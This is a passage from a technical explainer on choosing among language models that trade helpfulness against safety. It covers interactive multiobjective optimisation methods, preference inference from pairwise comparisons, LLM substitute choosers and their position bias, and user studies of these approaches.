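The method depends less on the other models in the set than the knee rules do. If A is removed, the ranges become 39 and 24, and D still wins because its larger gap is 0.128, compared with 0.25 for C. But the method is sensitive to the hoped-for scores, and a hope of (77, 90) selects C. Few people could say whether they hope for a helpfulness of 75 or 77, so it is better to treat the result as a step in a search than as a final choice. Some versions of the method also show the results of nearby hopes. For example, raising the hoped-for helpfulness from 75 to 80 selects C, which the chooser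 can then compare with D.

The main advantage is that the chooser sets targets in the same units as the results. They can ask for 90 percent safety and see that the model reaches 87, without having to translate the request into weights. Like fixed scales, though, this works less well for reward-model scores, which few people can interpret.

### Saying what should improve

NIMBUS, which Miettinen developed and later extended with Mäkelä, starts from a current solution instead of a hope. The chooser puts each objective into one of five classes:

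- improve as much as possible
- improve up to a stated level
- keep at the current level
- allow to worsen, down to a stated limit
- change freely.

On a Pareto front, one objective can improve only if another gets worse, so the user must allow at least one to get worse. The software turns the classes into one to four formulas and shows the results.

A chooser looking at C might ask for safety to improve up to 90 percent and let helpfulness fall to 65. D is the only model that is safer than C and still within the limit, so the software returns D. The chooser also learns that no model with helpfulness of at least 65 reaches 90 percent safety. If they then let helpfulness fall to 60, they get E.

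With two objectives, classification is little more than setting a minimum level and adjusting it. It is more useful with five or six, where the chooser can allow brevity to get worse but not accuracy. According to Miettinen and colleagues, a classification can always be turned into a reference point, but not the other way round, because a hoped-for level doesn't show how far the chooser would let an objective fall.

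### Moving along the front

Other methods let the chooser steer along the front in real time. Korhonen and Wallenius designed Pareto Race, published in 1988, to work like driving a car. The chooser holds down a key to move and watches bars that show the scores changing. They can brake, reverse, turn towards another objective or set an objective's current level as its minimum. The software moves a reference point steadily in the chosen direction and keeps projecting it onto the front.

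In the example, a chooser could start with the reference point at C, (76, 84), and move it towards safety in steps, each lowering helpfulness by one point and raising safety by one. C stays on the screen for the first two steps, D replaces it at the third, and E replaces D at the ninth. The scores jump at each replacement because the models are seven separate ones. They would change more smoothly with an adjustable model.

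Pareto Race was made for linear problems, where new solutions are quick to compute. Pareto Navigator extends the idea to problems where each solution is slow to compute. The developer computes a few solutions, and the software uses them to estimate the rest of the front. The chooser explores this estimate, and the software looks for a real solution only when they find somewhere they like. A developer could use this to avoid training models that nobody wants, but the estimate can be too optimistic. If the developer had trained only A, C, E and G, drawing a straight line between C and E would give an estimate of 88.3 percent safety at a helpfulness of 70. The chooser might stop there, and the developer might then train D and get 87 percent.

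Measurement error also limits how finely anyone can choose among the models. Even with 1,000 test prompts, a one-point change in the safety score is often noise.

### Does the starting point matter?

People who state weights tend to stay too close to the first number they see, and the first model in any of these searches could anchor them in the same way. Buchanan and Corner tested for this effect in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997) by having people solve a problem with three objectives, using either the Zionts-Wallenius method or a free search in which they could look wherever they liked. The starting point appeared to anchor the final choice with the Zionts-Wallenius method, but its effect was not statistically significant in free search.

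Buchanan and Corner suggest that the difference comes from the structure of the method. This is plausible, since the Zionts-Wallenius method moves between neighbours and closes off part of the range after every answer, while someone searching freely can jump to the other end and come back. But a non-significant effect doesn't show that free search had no anchoring, or even that it had reliably less than the Zionts-Wallenius method.

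People also tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Every move along a Pareto front involves a loss, so a search can get stuck. Suppose a chooser values one point of helpfulness the same as one point of safety, but counts every loss double. Starting from A, they accept the move to B, which loses 1 point of helpfulness and gains 14 of safety, and then the move to C, which loses 3 and gains 10. They refuse to go on to E because the loss of 14 points of helpfulness counts as 28 and the gain in safety is only 10. Starting from G, the same person moves to F and then to E, but refuses to go on to C, which would lose 10 points of safety and gain 14 of helpfulness. They end up with C or E depending only on where the software started.

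### Starting from a poor point

The NAUTILUS methods try to avoid this by starting from a point so poor that every objective can improve. Miettinen and Ruiz say they were motivated by anchoring and by people's tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. They also cite experiments in which people who had to make explicit trade-offs felt more conflicted about their decisions.

The starting point combines the worst score on each objective, which is (40, 60) in the example. The chooser says how many steps they want to take, and each step goes part of the way towards a solution on the front. With n steps left, including the present one, the formula is

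next point = ((n − 1)/n) × current point + (1/n) × target solution.

The last step reaches the target. Every earlier point is worse than some real solution on all objectives, and may not correspond to any real solution.

In the original NAUTILUS, the chooser says which objectives should improve most, and the software runs a new optimisation at each step. For language models, that could mean more training while the chooser waits. *E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) moved all of the heavy computation to the beginning. The developer first computes a set of solutions that covers the front. At each step, the software groups the solutions that are still reachable, picks a representative of each group, and shows the chooser a point part of the way from the current position to each representative. The chooser only has to pick one of these points. This suits a family of models that a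 developer has already trained, because the search needs no further training.

Suppose the chooser asks for three steps with three points each, and the software picks B, D and F as representatives for the first step, then C, E and F for the second.

| Step | Points shown | Chooser's pick | Models still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (53, 64.7), (50, 69), (44, 72.3) | (50, 69) | B, C, D, E, F |
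| 2 | (63, 76.5), (56, 81.5), (51, 83) | (56, 81.5) | C, D, E |
| 3 | C (76, 84), D (70, 87), E (62, 94) | D | D |

A model stays reachable if it is at least as good as the current point on every objective. The software shows the range of scores still reachable from each point. The person choosing can go back a step or change the number of steps.

Both objectives improve at every step, but the designers' term for the method, "trade-off-free", is a little generous. In choosing between (63, 76.5) and (56, 81.5), the chooser still has to decide whether to give up 7 points of helpfulness for 5 of safety. The choice can also rule out models they may not be thinking about. Picking (63, 76.5) would have ruled out E, whose helpfulness is 62. The last step, choosing between C, D and E, is an ordinary trade-off. The method's advantage is that the chooser reaches this step without first getting used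 to A or G.

The starting point also depends on the extreme models, as the knee rules did. Adding a model that refuses everything, with scores of (0, 100), would move the starting point to (0, 60) and change the intermediate points. The chooser could, however, pick a different starting point.

### Tests with people

One experiment compared E-NAUTILUS, NIMBUS and the reference point method on 164 economics and business students in Spain. Each student used one method to balance economic, environmental and social objectives. E-NAUTILUS users reported the least effort and frustration, even though they spent the most time on the task. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution and felt most strongly that the method responded to their wishes. But 43 percent of them started over at least once, compared with 18 percent for the reference point method and 9 percent for E-NAUTILUS.

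The reference point method did worst overall. Sixteen of its 56 users stopped because they couldn't reach a satisfactory compromise or couldn't get the method to work, compared with 4 of 44 for NIMBUS and 6 of 64 for E-NAUTILUS. The students could easily type in the scores they hoped for, but they seem to have struggled to work out which scores would produce a result they liked.

These results support the researchers' recommendation to use E-NAUTILUS to explore and NIMBUS to refine, but they don't show that either method leads to better choices. The students had no real stake in the problem, and the experiment measured only their opinions of the methods. It didn't test whether a different starting point would have changed their final solution, so the main argument for NAUTILUS still needs a direct test.

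In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which the chooser sets a target and a strict limit for each objective. The chooser adjusts one number at a time, and the software treats each adjustment as an imprecise sign of what they want. It also checks whether relaxing a limit slightly would allow a much better result. If the safety limit in the example were 85 percent, the software might find that lowering it to 84 would add 6 points of helpfulness.

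Their 21 participants, recruited online, chose computer-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. They trusted this method more than ranking the images or choosing between pairs, but rated its mental effort higher, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the others. After two rounds, they had found better images than with pairs or full rankings, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The check on limits seems to have helped people stop sooner after a good image had appeared.

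However, the researchers told participants what balance to aim for, so the study shows how well people can steer towards a known goal, which is easier than working out what they want. The same is largely true of a second test, in which one expert planned radiotherapy for three past patients and tried to match plans that doctors had already approved. In one case, the expert found a plan with slightly better tumour coverage than the approved one (96.0 percent against 95.6) and a lower dose to the bladder. With pairwise choices, the expert struggled to find anything better than 89.0 percent coverage, and the bladder dose was higher.

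*Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (2024) applies an earlier version of the targets-and-limits approach to a language model, searching for settings that make the model's answers both concise and informative. It uses simulated preferences rather than people's reactions to evaluate the options that the method shows.

### Tests with simulated choosers

Simulated choosers are common in this field because human experiments are expensive. Chen, Miettinen and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, point out that participants need to know the subject, and that what they learn from one method affects how they use the next. A program doesn't get tired and can be reset before each run. Their artificial chooser first places reference points in the largest unexplored gaps on the front, then concentrates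 on the most promising region. A formula scores the solutions, sometimes with random noise added to imitate human inconsistency.

Such tests can show whether a method can find a good solution for someone with known preferences. In the example, testing with a simulated chooser who wants the smallest worst shortfall would quickly show that the Zionts-Wallenius method misses D. But the simulation can't show whether people understand the questions, give up early, or want something different after seeing the options. It also can't show anchoring unless the programmer builds it in, and then the size of the effect is the programmer's guess. Chen, Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator follows fixed rules, while real choosers are more flexible and bring prior beliefs.

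### Searching in ordinary language

Language models can now handle the conversation with the chooser. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway that lets people search by typing requests. A language model turns each request into weights, priorities, limits or a reference point, and ordinary optimisation software does the search. The system then explains the result and how it interpreted the request, so the user can correct it.

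In one conversation with ParetoChat, a user asked for an equal balance between delivery cost and delivery time and got a plan costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes. ParetoChat set a reference point and found a plan at €25,000 and 34 minutes. It did not choose a plan that took exactly 30 minutes but cost €100,000, which Ceyhan attributes to the user's earlier interest in balance. The user said the cost had risen too much and asked for something in between. ParetoChat limited the search to the region between the two plans and found one at €14,000 and 35 minutes.

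The same translation could fail on the seven models. If a user asked for something between C and E, a weighted sum limited to that region would pick C or E again, because D is in a dent. ParetoChat detects repeats and tries up to three times with changed settings, so it might still find D. Using a reference point halfway between C and E, at (69, 89), would find D on the first try.

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference point method on standard optimisation problems with two to four objectives. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose among the solutions. It could see each solution's score under a hidden formula, but not the formula itself. With ParetoChat, it looked at 5 to 7 solutions on average, compared with 9 to 25 for the other methods. Part of this difference arises because ParetoChat returns one solution per request, while the others can return several.

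Ceyhan measured how far the final choice fell short of the best solution, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst solutions on the front. With two objectives and a weighted sum as the hidden formula, ParetoChat's average gap on one type of problem was 0.8 percent, about the same as NIMBUS's 1.0 percent and smaller than the reference point method's 2.8 percent. When the formula penalised large shortfalls more heavily, ParetoChat had the largest gap on all four types of problem.

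Longer conversations helped the search find the best solution. On problems with three objectives and a weighted-sum formula, it did so in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan told the simulated chooser to continue for at least 15 rounds, this rose to 9 of 30, but the chooser had to look at nearly twice as many solutions. It isn't clear how many people would have the patience to look at that many.

In a trial on real courier data, ParetoChat failed in a different way. When a user asked for the least possible delivery delay, ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8 and found a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked for the minimum again and got the same plan. After a third request, ParetoChat raised the weight to 0.9 and reduced the delay to 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only after the user named the technical method for doing so. The resulting plan still had a delay of 285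 minutes and was worse than the previous one on another objective.

Ordinary language makes it easier for users to say what they want from a language model, but it doesn't make the request more precise. Someone who says "safety comes first" may mean absolute priority, a high weight or a strict minimum, which could lead to G, F or E. The system must therefore show the user how it interpreted the request, but this only helps if the user understands the difference between a weight and a priority.

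### When to stop

According to Miettinen and colleagues, a search ends when the chooser finds a solution they like, when the chooser gets tired, or when the method's own stopping rule is met. In the last case, they say, the analyst should check that the chooser agrees to stop.

A stopping rule can come with a mathematical proof. Zionts and Wallenius proved that their method converges, assuming that the chooser has a stable underlying preference of a suitable form and that the range of options has no dents. In the three-question search, E is certainly the best model for anyone who has a fixed exchange rate and answers correctly. But if someone with a rate of 0.65, who should prefer E to C, refuses that trade-off by accident, the search ends at C with no further questions to catch the mistake. Statistical methods for inferring preferences from comparisons allow for wrong answers.

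With reference points and navigation, the search usually ends when the user is satisfied instead. Miettinen and colleagues argue that this "psychological convergence" deserves more attention than mathematical convergence, because people form their preferences during the search. That seems right, but a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that they have found the best model. In an experiment with a free-search method, management students settled on a solution unexpectedly fast, even though they persistently preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A dislike of losses could explain why they stopped early, since every further move would have meant giving something up.

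A developer can check for this with little extra work by running the search again from the other end of the family. If the chooser who counts losses double ends at C the first time and E the second, the developer should not treat either result as final. The developer can then show the chooser C, D and E side by side, without presenting any of them as the current choice.

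## Inferring the trade-off from comparisons of outputs

Zionts and Wallenius's search relies on a few yes-or-no answers, while statistical methods use many choices and allow for mistakes. The person reads two replies to the same request, picks the better one, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. Software then estimates the weights that best explain the choices. These methods suit someone who can't put a number on how much they value safety but can easily say which of two replies they prefer.

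### From choices to weights

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies the reward models in ordinary RLHF. Let d_H be the first answer's helpfulness score minus the second's, and d_S the same difference for safety. If w is the person's weight on helpfulness, the chance that they pick the first answer is

P = σ( (w × d_H + (1 − w) × d_S) / τ ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

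The temperature τ describes how consistently the person picks the answer with the higher weighted total. They almost always pick it when τ is close to zero, and they pick almost at random when τ is large.

Suppose the developer grades every answer from 0 to 100 on both objectives, so that weights inferred from answers also apply to the seven models' scores. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that τ is 0.5 and that the weight on helpfulness is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely at the start. The person compares two answers and picks the first, which scores 20 points higher on helpfulness and 10 points lower on safety than the second. Dividing both differences by the larger one gives d_H = 1 and d_S = −0.5.

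| Weight on helpfulness | Best of the seven models | Chance of this choice | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | F | 0.40 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | C | 0.62 | 33% | 34% |
| 0.8 | B | 0.80 | 33% | 44% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the choice and rescales the results to add up to one. The average weight rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

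Next, the person rejects an answer that is 10 points more helpful but 20 points less safe than the alternative. That moves the average back to 0.50 and raises the probability of the middle weight to 38 percent. If the person accepted the first trade and rejected the second ten times each, the probability of the middle weight would reach 76 percent. No single choice determines the estimate, so an occasional mistake does little harm, but a reliable estimate takes many choices.

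### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use estimates of this kind to build a model for a particular person. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), starts with one expert for each reward, as rewarded soups does. It estimates how much weight the person gives each reward, then merges the experts in those proportions.

1. It scores both answers in each comparison on every reward, after rescaling the rewards to a common spread.
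2. It subtracts one answer's scores from the other's and divides by the largest difference. This keeps the direction of the trade-off but discards its size.
3. It starts from a prior, a description of which weights are plausible before any choices, that gives every reward the same expected weight. The temperature has a prior too.
4. It updates the prior with all the choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The result, the posterior, describes which weights are still plausible.
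5. It takes the average of the posterior and uses it as the merging proportions.

With no comparisons, BPM merges all the experts equally. Adapting to a new person takes a calculation and a merge, but no new training.

Shen and colleagues tested BPM on summaries of radiology reports, image captions and short stories, with libraries of 29, 21 and 16 experts. Language models played the people choosing a model, such as an emergency doctor or a children's librarian. Each simulated person supplied comparisons and later judged the finished models on new material. The table gives the share of decided judgements that BPM won after 100 comparisons. A figure below 50 means the judges preferred the other method.

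| BPM against | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even merge | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Original model, before expert training | 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the same choices | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The comparisons carry useful information, since BPM beat the even merge on all three tasks. But the first row overstates its advantage a little because it leaves out ties and cases where the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Counting each of those as half a win lowers the figures to 76.5, 71.9 and 58.6 percent.

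The third and fourth rows are less favourable to BPM. Maximum likelihood uses no prior and picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The judges preferred its models to BPM's on every task. Spectral Souping, which can subtract an expert as well as add one, did better still. BPM probably did worse because its prior pulls the weights towards an even merge, which was a poor model for these people. Fine-tuning also beat BPM, though it needs a separate training run for each person.

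The prior makes the inferred proportions more stable. Shen and colleagues compared the proportions that each method inferred from different samples of 100 choices by the same person. On summaries, the average distance between them was 0.47 for BPM and 0.81 for maximum likelihood, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.

BPM also estimates how uncertain its weights are, but with few comparisons these estimates provide little information about the person. In simulations that matched BPM's assumptions, its 90 percent intervals contained the true values about 89 percent of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. Intervals based on the prior alone, without any of the choices, contained the true values just as often and were slightly narrower.

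The only human test had one participant, who was also one of the researchers. The participant chose captions first as if for a children's picture book and then as if for a photography magazine, making about 100 decided comparisons for each. They then judged new captions without knowing which model had written them. The picture-book model beat the even merge by 44 to 8 with 48 ties, and the magazine model beat it by 84 to 7 with 9 ties. Each model also beat the other by a wide margin when the captions were judged for the purpose it was fitted to. The participant knew the hypothesis and was following instructions, so the test shows that the method can work with human choices but doesn't show how well it would recover what ordinary users want.

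### Two assumptions behind the merge

BPM needs one assumption to find the right weights and another to turn them into the right model. The first is that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with fixed weights and a fixed temperature. This doesn't hold for someone who insists on a minimum of safety or whose answers drift over time. With enough comparisons, BPM still converges in such cases, but only to the closest weighted sum for the pairs the person saw, so different pairs could give different weights.

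The second assumption is that the right weights for scoring answers are also the right proportions for merging experts. To test this on captions, Shen and colleagues used the inferred weights to score 42 candidates (the 21 experts, the even merge and 20 random merges). They picked the best candidate on half the images and compared it with BPM's merge on the other half. The chosen candidate scored higher in 125 of 126 cases, and it was always a single expert rather than a merge. So BPM's merge is usually not the best available model by BPM's own estimate of what the person wants.

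Developers should not necessarily pick the top-scoring candidate instead, because models chosen that way did far worse with the simulated judges on summaries. After 100 comparisons, their win rate against the even merge was 53.5 percentage points below BPM's. The two checks used different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that the weighted score leaves out much of what determined the judges' choices.

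A developer who has already trained the models can avoid the second assumption by measuring them and applying the weights to their scores. The average weight is then a reasonable summary for the seven models, because each model's total changes linearly with the weight. The model with the highest total at the average weight therefore also has the highest expected total. At the average weight of 0.57, that model is C. The method still can't choose D, because it ranks models by a weighted sum.

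### Choosing which models to compare

BPM uses whatever comparisons it is given. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes CUPID, a method that chooses the next comparison, within limits on money and the number of rounds. Its goal is to pick one model for long-term use from a pool of existing ones. In each round, the person types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks one.

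CUPID estimates how much the person values each model and how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes several unnamed objectives, so nobody has to specify the person's own. It estimates each model's value under each objective and updates its estimate of which objectives matter. The next pair consists of the two models with the highest optimistic scores, which are the estimated value plus 1.5 times the uncertainty. Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for C, 0.9 for E and 0.2 for A, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The optimistic scores are 1.15, 1.50 and 0.65, so the person sees C and E. E scores higher than C because its estimate is less certain and it could still turn out to be the best.

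If the person types a remark such as "I want a cheaper model", a separate language model marks the candidates that fit, and CUPID gives them a bonus. CUPID also subtracts a price penalty that grows when spending is higher than planned. With a budget of $1 for ten rounds, a round that costs 30 cents makes expensive models less likely to appear in the next one.

Since CUPID values each model directly and doesn't compute its value from fixed weights on measured scores, nothing prevents it from settling on D.

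Nguyen and colleagues ran two blinded studies, one with 41 people choosing text models and one with 10 choosing image models. Each participant used CUPID alongside a method based on LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. Participants then tried each method's winning model on new requests and rated the model from 1 to 5.

| Study | CUPID better on budget | Worse on budget | CUPID better on quality | Worse on quality |
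|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (41 people) | 56% | 12% | 41% | 39% |
| Images (10 people) | 70% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The budget differences are statistically significant but expected, because the rival method ignored cost and participants saw the totals before rating. Neither quality difference is significant. Nguyen and colleagues argue that CUPID helps most when people find their aims hard to state, and the results fit that claim. On quality, CUPID lost more often than it won when participants had explicit requirements, but won 67 percent to 13 percent when they followed their own tastes in text. But that group had only 15 people, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The safest conclusion is that CUPID saved money without a detectable loss of quality.

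### What comparisons can't reveal

A person's choice between two answers gives information only about the ways the answers differ. If two safety scores always rise and fall together, for example, choices can show how much the person cares about the two combined, but the prior alone determines how that weight is divided between them. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that, with L rewards, n comparisons can inform at most n independent directions, and never more than L − 1. Ten comparisons with the 29 radiology rewards therefore leave at least 18 directions to the prior.

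The prior isn't neutral either. Ten of those 29 rewards measure how closely the wording matches a reference text, so giving every reward the same expected weight puts about a third of the total on matching the wording before anyone has made a choice. Splitting an objective into parts inflates its stated weight in much the same way.

With only two objectives, pairs that involve no real conflict can still bias the estimate. If two answers are equally safe, anybody would pick the more helpful one, whatever their trade-off, so the choice is no evidence of how much safety they would give up. But in the hand calculation, this choice is more probable under a high weight on helpfulness, so the average rises from 0.50 to 0.53. After twenty such choices it would be 0.78, which selects B. BPM also estimates the temperature, so it can attribute some of the pattern to consistency, but its estimate of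 the trade-off would still drift towards helpfulness. A developer should therefore make sure that most pairs involve a real conflict between the objectives.

Inferring the trade-off from comparisons is difficult for safety because everyday requests rarely test it, which also makes a safety slider hard to judge. CUPID's participants could have learned a lot about helpfulness but almost nothing about how the models handle a question about poisons. The developer would have to add such requests deliberately.

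Preferences that aren't on the list cause a different kind of error. Suppose somebody likes short answers, and the more cautious answers are shorter. In the first comparison, they pick the less helpful answer because it is brief. The calculation can only count this as concern for safety, so the average weight on helpfulness falls to 0.40, which selects E instead of C. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the estimate's uncertainty without making it more accurate. One of Shen and colleagues' simulated readers liked stories in which wrongdoers make amends. None of the 16 story rewards measures that, so BPM could represent it only through qualities such as empathy or coherence.

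### Letting people correct the inference

One remedy is to show people what the software has concluded about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) begins with the same problem of attributing a choice to a reason. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet, but the choice alone gives a statistical model no basis for favoring one explanation over the other.

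Their method prompts a language model to give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then to condense those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. The language model compares options on each dimension, and the software learns how each dimension relates to the long list of numbers representing an option. The software then infers preferences only along the named dimensions.

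After each choice, the software shows the person what it would infer about their preferences on the three dimensions where the options differed most. In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In another, they can change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The final estimate is a compromise between the person's choices and these corrections.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the estimates predicted choices that hadn't been used in the estimation. Named dimensions predicted better than the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The corrections had a further effect, which was smaller and less consistent.

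| Kind of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when there were few choices to learn from. The researchers tuned the strength of the corrections after the experiment, using data from other participants, so a new application would need a pilot study first.

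In every version, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections. They clearly preferred it for films (top row), although it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval of an inferred profile therefore doesn't prove that it is right. People may like a description because they helped to write it, or because it describes who they would like to be. The profile may also capture something real that 20 film choices don't show.

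A display of this kind would at least let someone who likes short answers see the mistake and remove the claim that they value caution. But participants couldn't add their own dimensions, so this person could correct the mistake fully only if brevity was already on display. The approach is also less developed for chatbots. For language-model answers, 15 dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17 percent in the other areas, and nobody has yet tested those dimensions with people.

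### Language models as substitute choosers

All of these methods take up a person's time. A developer might instead ask the person to write down their priorities and have a language model make the comparisons. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In one, the language model turns the priorities into weights, finds the option that scores highest, critiques it, revises the weights and repeats. In the other, it picks the best option from each of several random batches, then the best of those.

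Jovine and colleagues tested both versions on flights, headphones and 4,938 possible university exam timetables. For each task, one experienced person wrote the priorities and ranked a shortlist by hand. The weights version worked well where weighted sums could easily select options on that shortlist. The researchers measure this with *concordance*, the share of 10,000 random sets of weights whose top option is on the shortlist. It ranged from 0.0015 for the timetables to 0.34 for one of the flight searches. When they dropped strict requirements from the headphones request, such as a firm budget, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and the weights version improved significantly. In the running example, a chooser whose shortlist contained only D would have a concordance of zero. Computing concordance requires the person's ranking, though, so it is more useful for explaining failures than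 for predicting them.

The tournament doesn't depend on weights and gave more consistent results across tasks, but it can miss good candidates. With 24 batches of 32, any particular timetable has only about a 14 percent chance of being included. A family of seven models would fit in a single batch, so none would be left out.

Four other people also worked from the same written priorities. Some made excellent choices, but many picked an option outside the original person's shortlist, and the language models chose from that shortlist more consistently. Four is a small sample, and each task had only one person's ranking to match. Still, if human readers disagree this much about what a written request means, the request probably leaves out a good part of the writer's preference.

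A substitute should at least agree with itself. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this with two open models from the Qwen3.5 family, playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager. The models chose between ways of running an emergency department, where shorter waits required a minor injuries unit to open for longer. Each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers added a term for order to the Bradley-Terry formula:

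log-odds of choosing the shorter wait = a × (waiting time saved) − b × (extra opening hours) + γz,

where z is 1 if the option with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second. The weight on waiting time is a / (a + b), and γ measures the pull of the first position.

The pull towards the first option was strong. The smaller model picked the same option in both orders for only 19 to 26 percent of pairs, and the larger one for 29 to 61 percent. For the smaller model, always predicting the first option was right 86 to 90 percent of the time, and taking the waiting times and opening hours into account didn't improve the predictions. The smaller model sometimes chose an option that was worse on both counts, but only when that option came first. The larger model never did this, but it still tended to choose the first option when each option was better on one count.

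The inferred weights were correspondingly imprecise. For the smaller model as patient or physician, the 95 percent interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, the full possible range. The clearest result was for the larger model as operations manager, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.80. Using waiting times and opening hours as well as order improved predictions in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

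Repeating the questions in the same order wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the models then gave the same answer 75 to 90 percent of the time. Anyone who uses a language model to choose between outputs should therefore show it every pair in both orders. These were small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and stronger ones may do better, but the simulated judges in the BPM experiments also reversed many of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

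Letting several substitutes confer can make the result worse by weakening or reversing the differences between their views. In a second experiment, on clinic appointments, models in three roles rated the importance of waiting, idle time and overtime. At first, the roles differed in the expected direction on all 12 of the researchers' measures. After three rounds of exchanging scores, only three of those differences clearly remained and six had reversed. When the models also exchanged written arguments, one clearly remained and three had reversed. A plain average of the original ratings would have kept each role's distinct view in the result.

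Even a perfectly consistent substitute might choose differently from the person it stands in for, and Boresta and colleagues didn't compare their models' choices with those of real patients or staff. A developer could check for differences by having the person make a few dozen of the same comparisons.

When the weight remains uncertain, whether it comes from people or from models, the developer can choose the option whose lowest total across the plausible weights is highest. Boresta and colleagues found that this cautious rule picked a different emergency department plan than the average weight did in five of six cases. The rule can also pick an option that no single weight would select. Suppose both scores are scaled from 0 to 1, and the developer knows only that the weight on helpfulness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. D's lowest total in that range is 0.72, compared with 0.69 for C and 0.62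 for E, so the rule picks D. On the original scores it picks C, so the developer has to choose the scales before looking at the result.

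## What people pick when they are shown the range

A developer can show a person the whole family of models, with their scores, and let them pick one instead of inferring their preferences from a hundred comparisons. Few researchers have studied people making this choice, and most of them used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than chatbots. These studies are usually about fairness. For example, a program that predicts which defendants will commit another crime can make fewer mistakes overall or spread its mistakes more evenly between racial groups, but often not both.

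### A family of crime predictors

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, ran the experiment closest to a developer's problem. They trained programs to predict reoffending from records of US defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. Such programs can produce false positives (defendants predicted to reoffend who don't) and false negatives (defendants predicted not to reoffend who do).

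To trade one kind of mistake for the other, the researchers varied a threshold. The program gives each defendant a probability of reoffending and predicts a new offence if the probability is above the threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. They also traced a Pareto front between total errors and the disparity between two groups, such as Black and White defendants. Writing FP and FN for the number of false positives and false negatives in each group, they defined

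disparity = max(|FP₁ − FP₀|, |FN₁ − FN₀|).

The data contained equal numbers from each group, so the counts are comparable. Cutting the racial disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, an average of about 2.9 extra errors for each one-person reduction in the disparity.

Yu and colleagues recruited 301 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and analysed the responses of the 286 who passed an attention check. Two groups used an interface where they could move a slider to set the threshold and pick a point on a curve to balance errors against disparity. One group's version showed a dot for every defendant, sorted into the two kinds of correct prediction and the two kinds of mistake. The other group's version gave the same numbers in words. A third group went straight to the questions without using an interface.

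| Group | People | Correct on basic concepts | Correct on trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interface | 107 | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| Dots | 93 | 70.9% | 55.8% |
| Text | 86 | 74.7% | 65.6% |

Both interfaces significantly improved people's answers about trade-offs, and the difference between the two was not significant. But only two questions covered trade-offs, and participants could apparently consult the interface while answering, so part of the gain may come from looking things up. People with an interface still got between a third and nearly half of the answers wrong. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding, since those without an interface rated theirs almost as highly as those with one.

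The 179 people who had an interface chose very different models. When trading false positives against false negatives, 29.4 percent chose the middle model, which also made the fewest errors in total. They may have wanted the fewest errors or simply preferred the middle of the slider. A family like the seven-model example could separate these explanations, because model D is in the middle but model C has the highest total score.

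Among the others, more people chose models with fewer false negatives than models with fewer false positives. By Yu and colleagues' own definitions, fewer false negatives means releasing fewer people who go on to reoffend, but they describe this choice as the opposite, a preference for releasing defendants who might reoffend.

When people traded errors against disparity, nearly two in five picked a model at one end of the range, which a knee rule would rarely do. About 39 people (21.8 percent) chose the model with the least disparity and about 30 (16.8 percent) chose the one with the fewest errors, a difference too small to show which end is more popular. Those who chose a model in between leaned towards less disparity.

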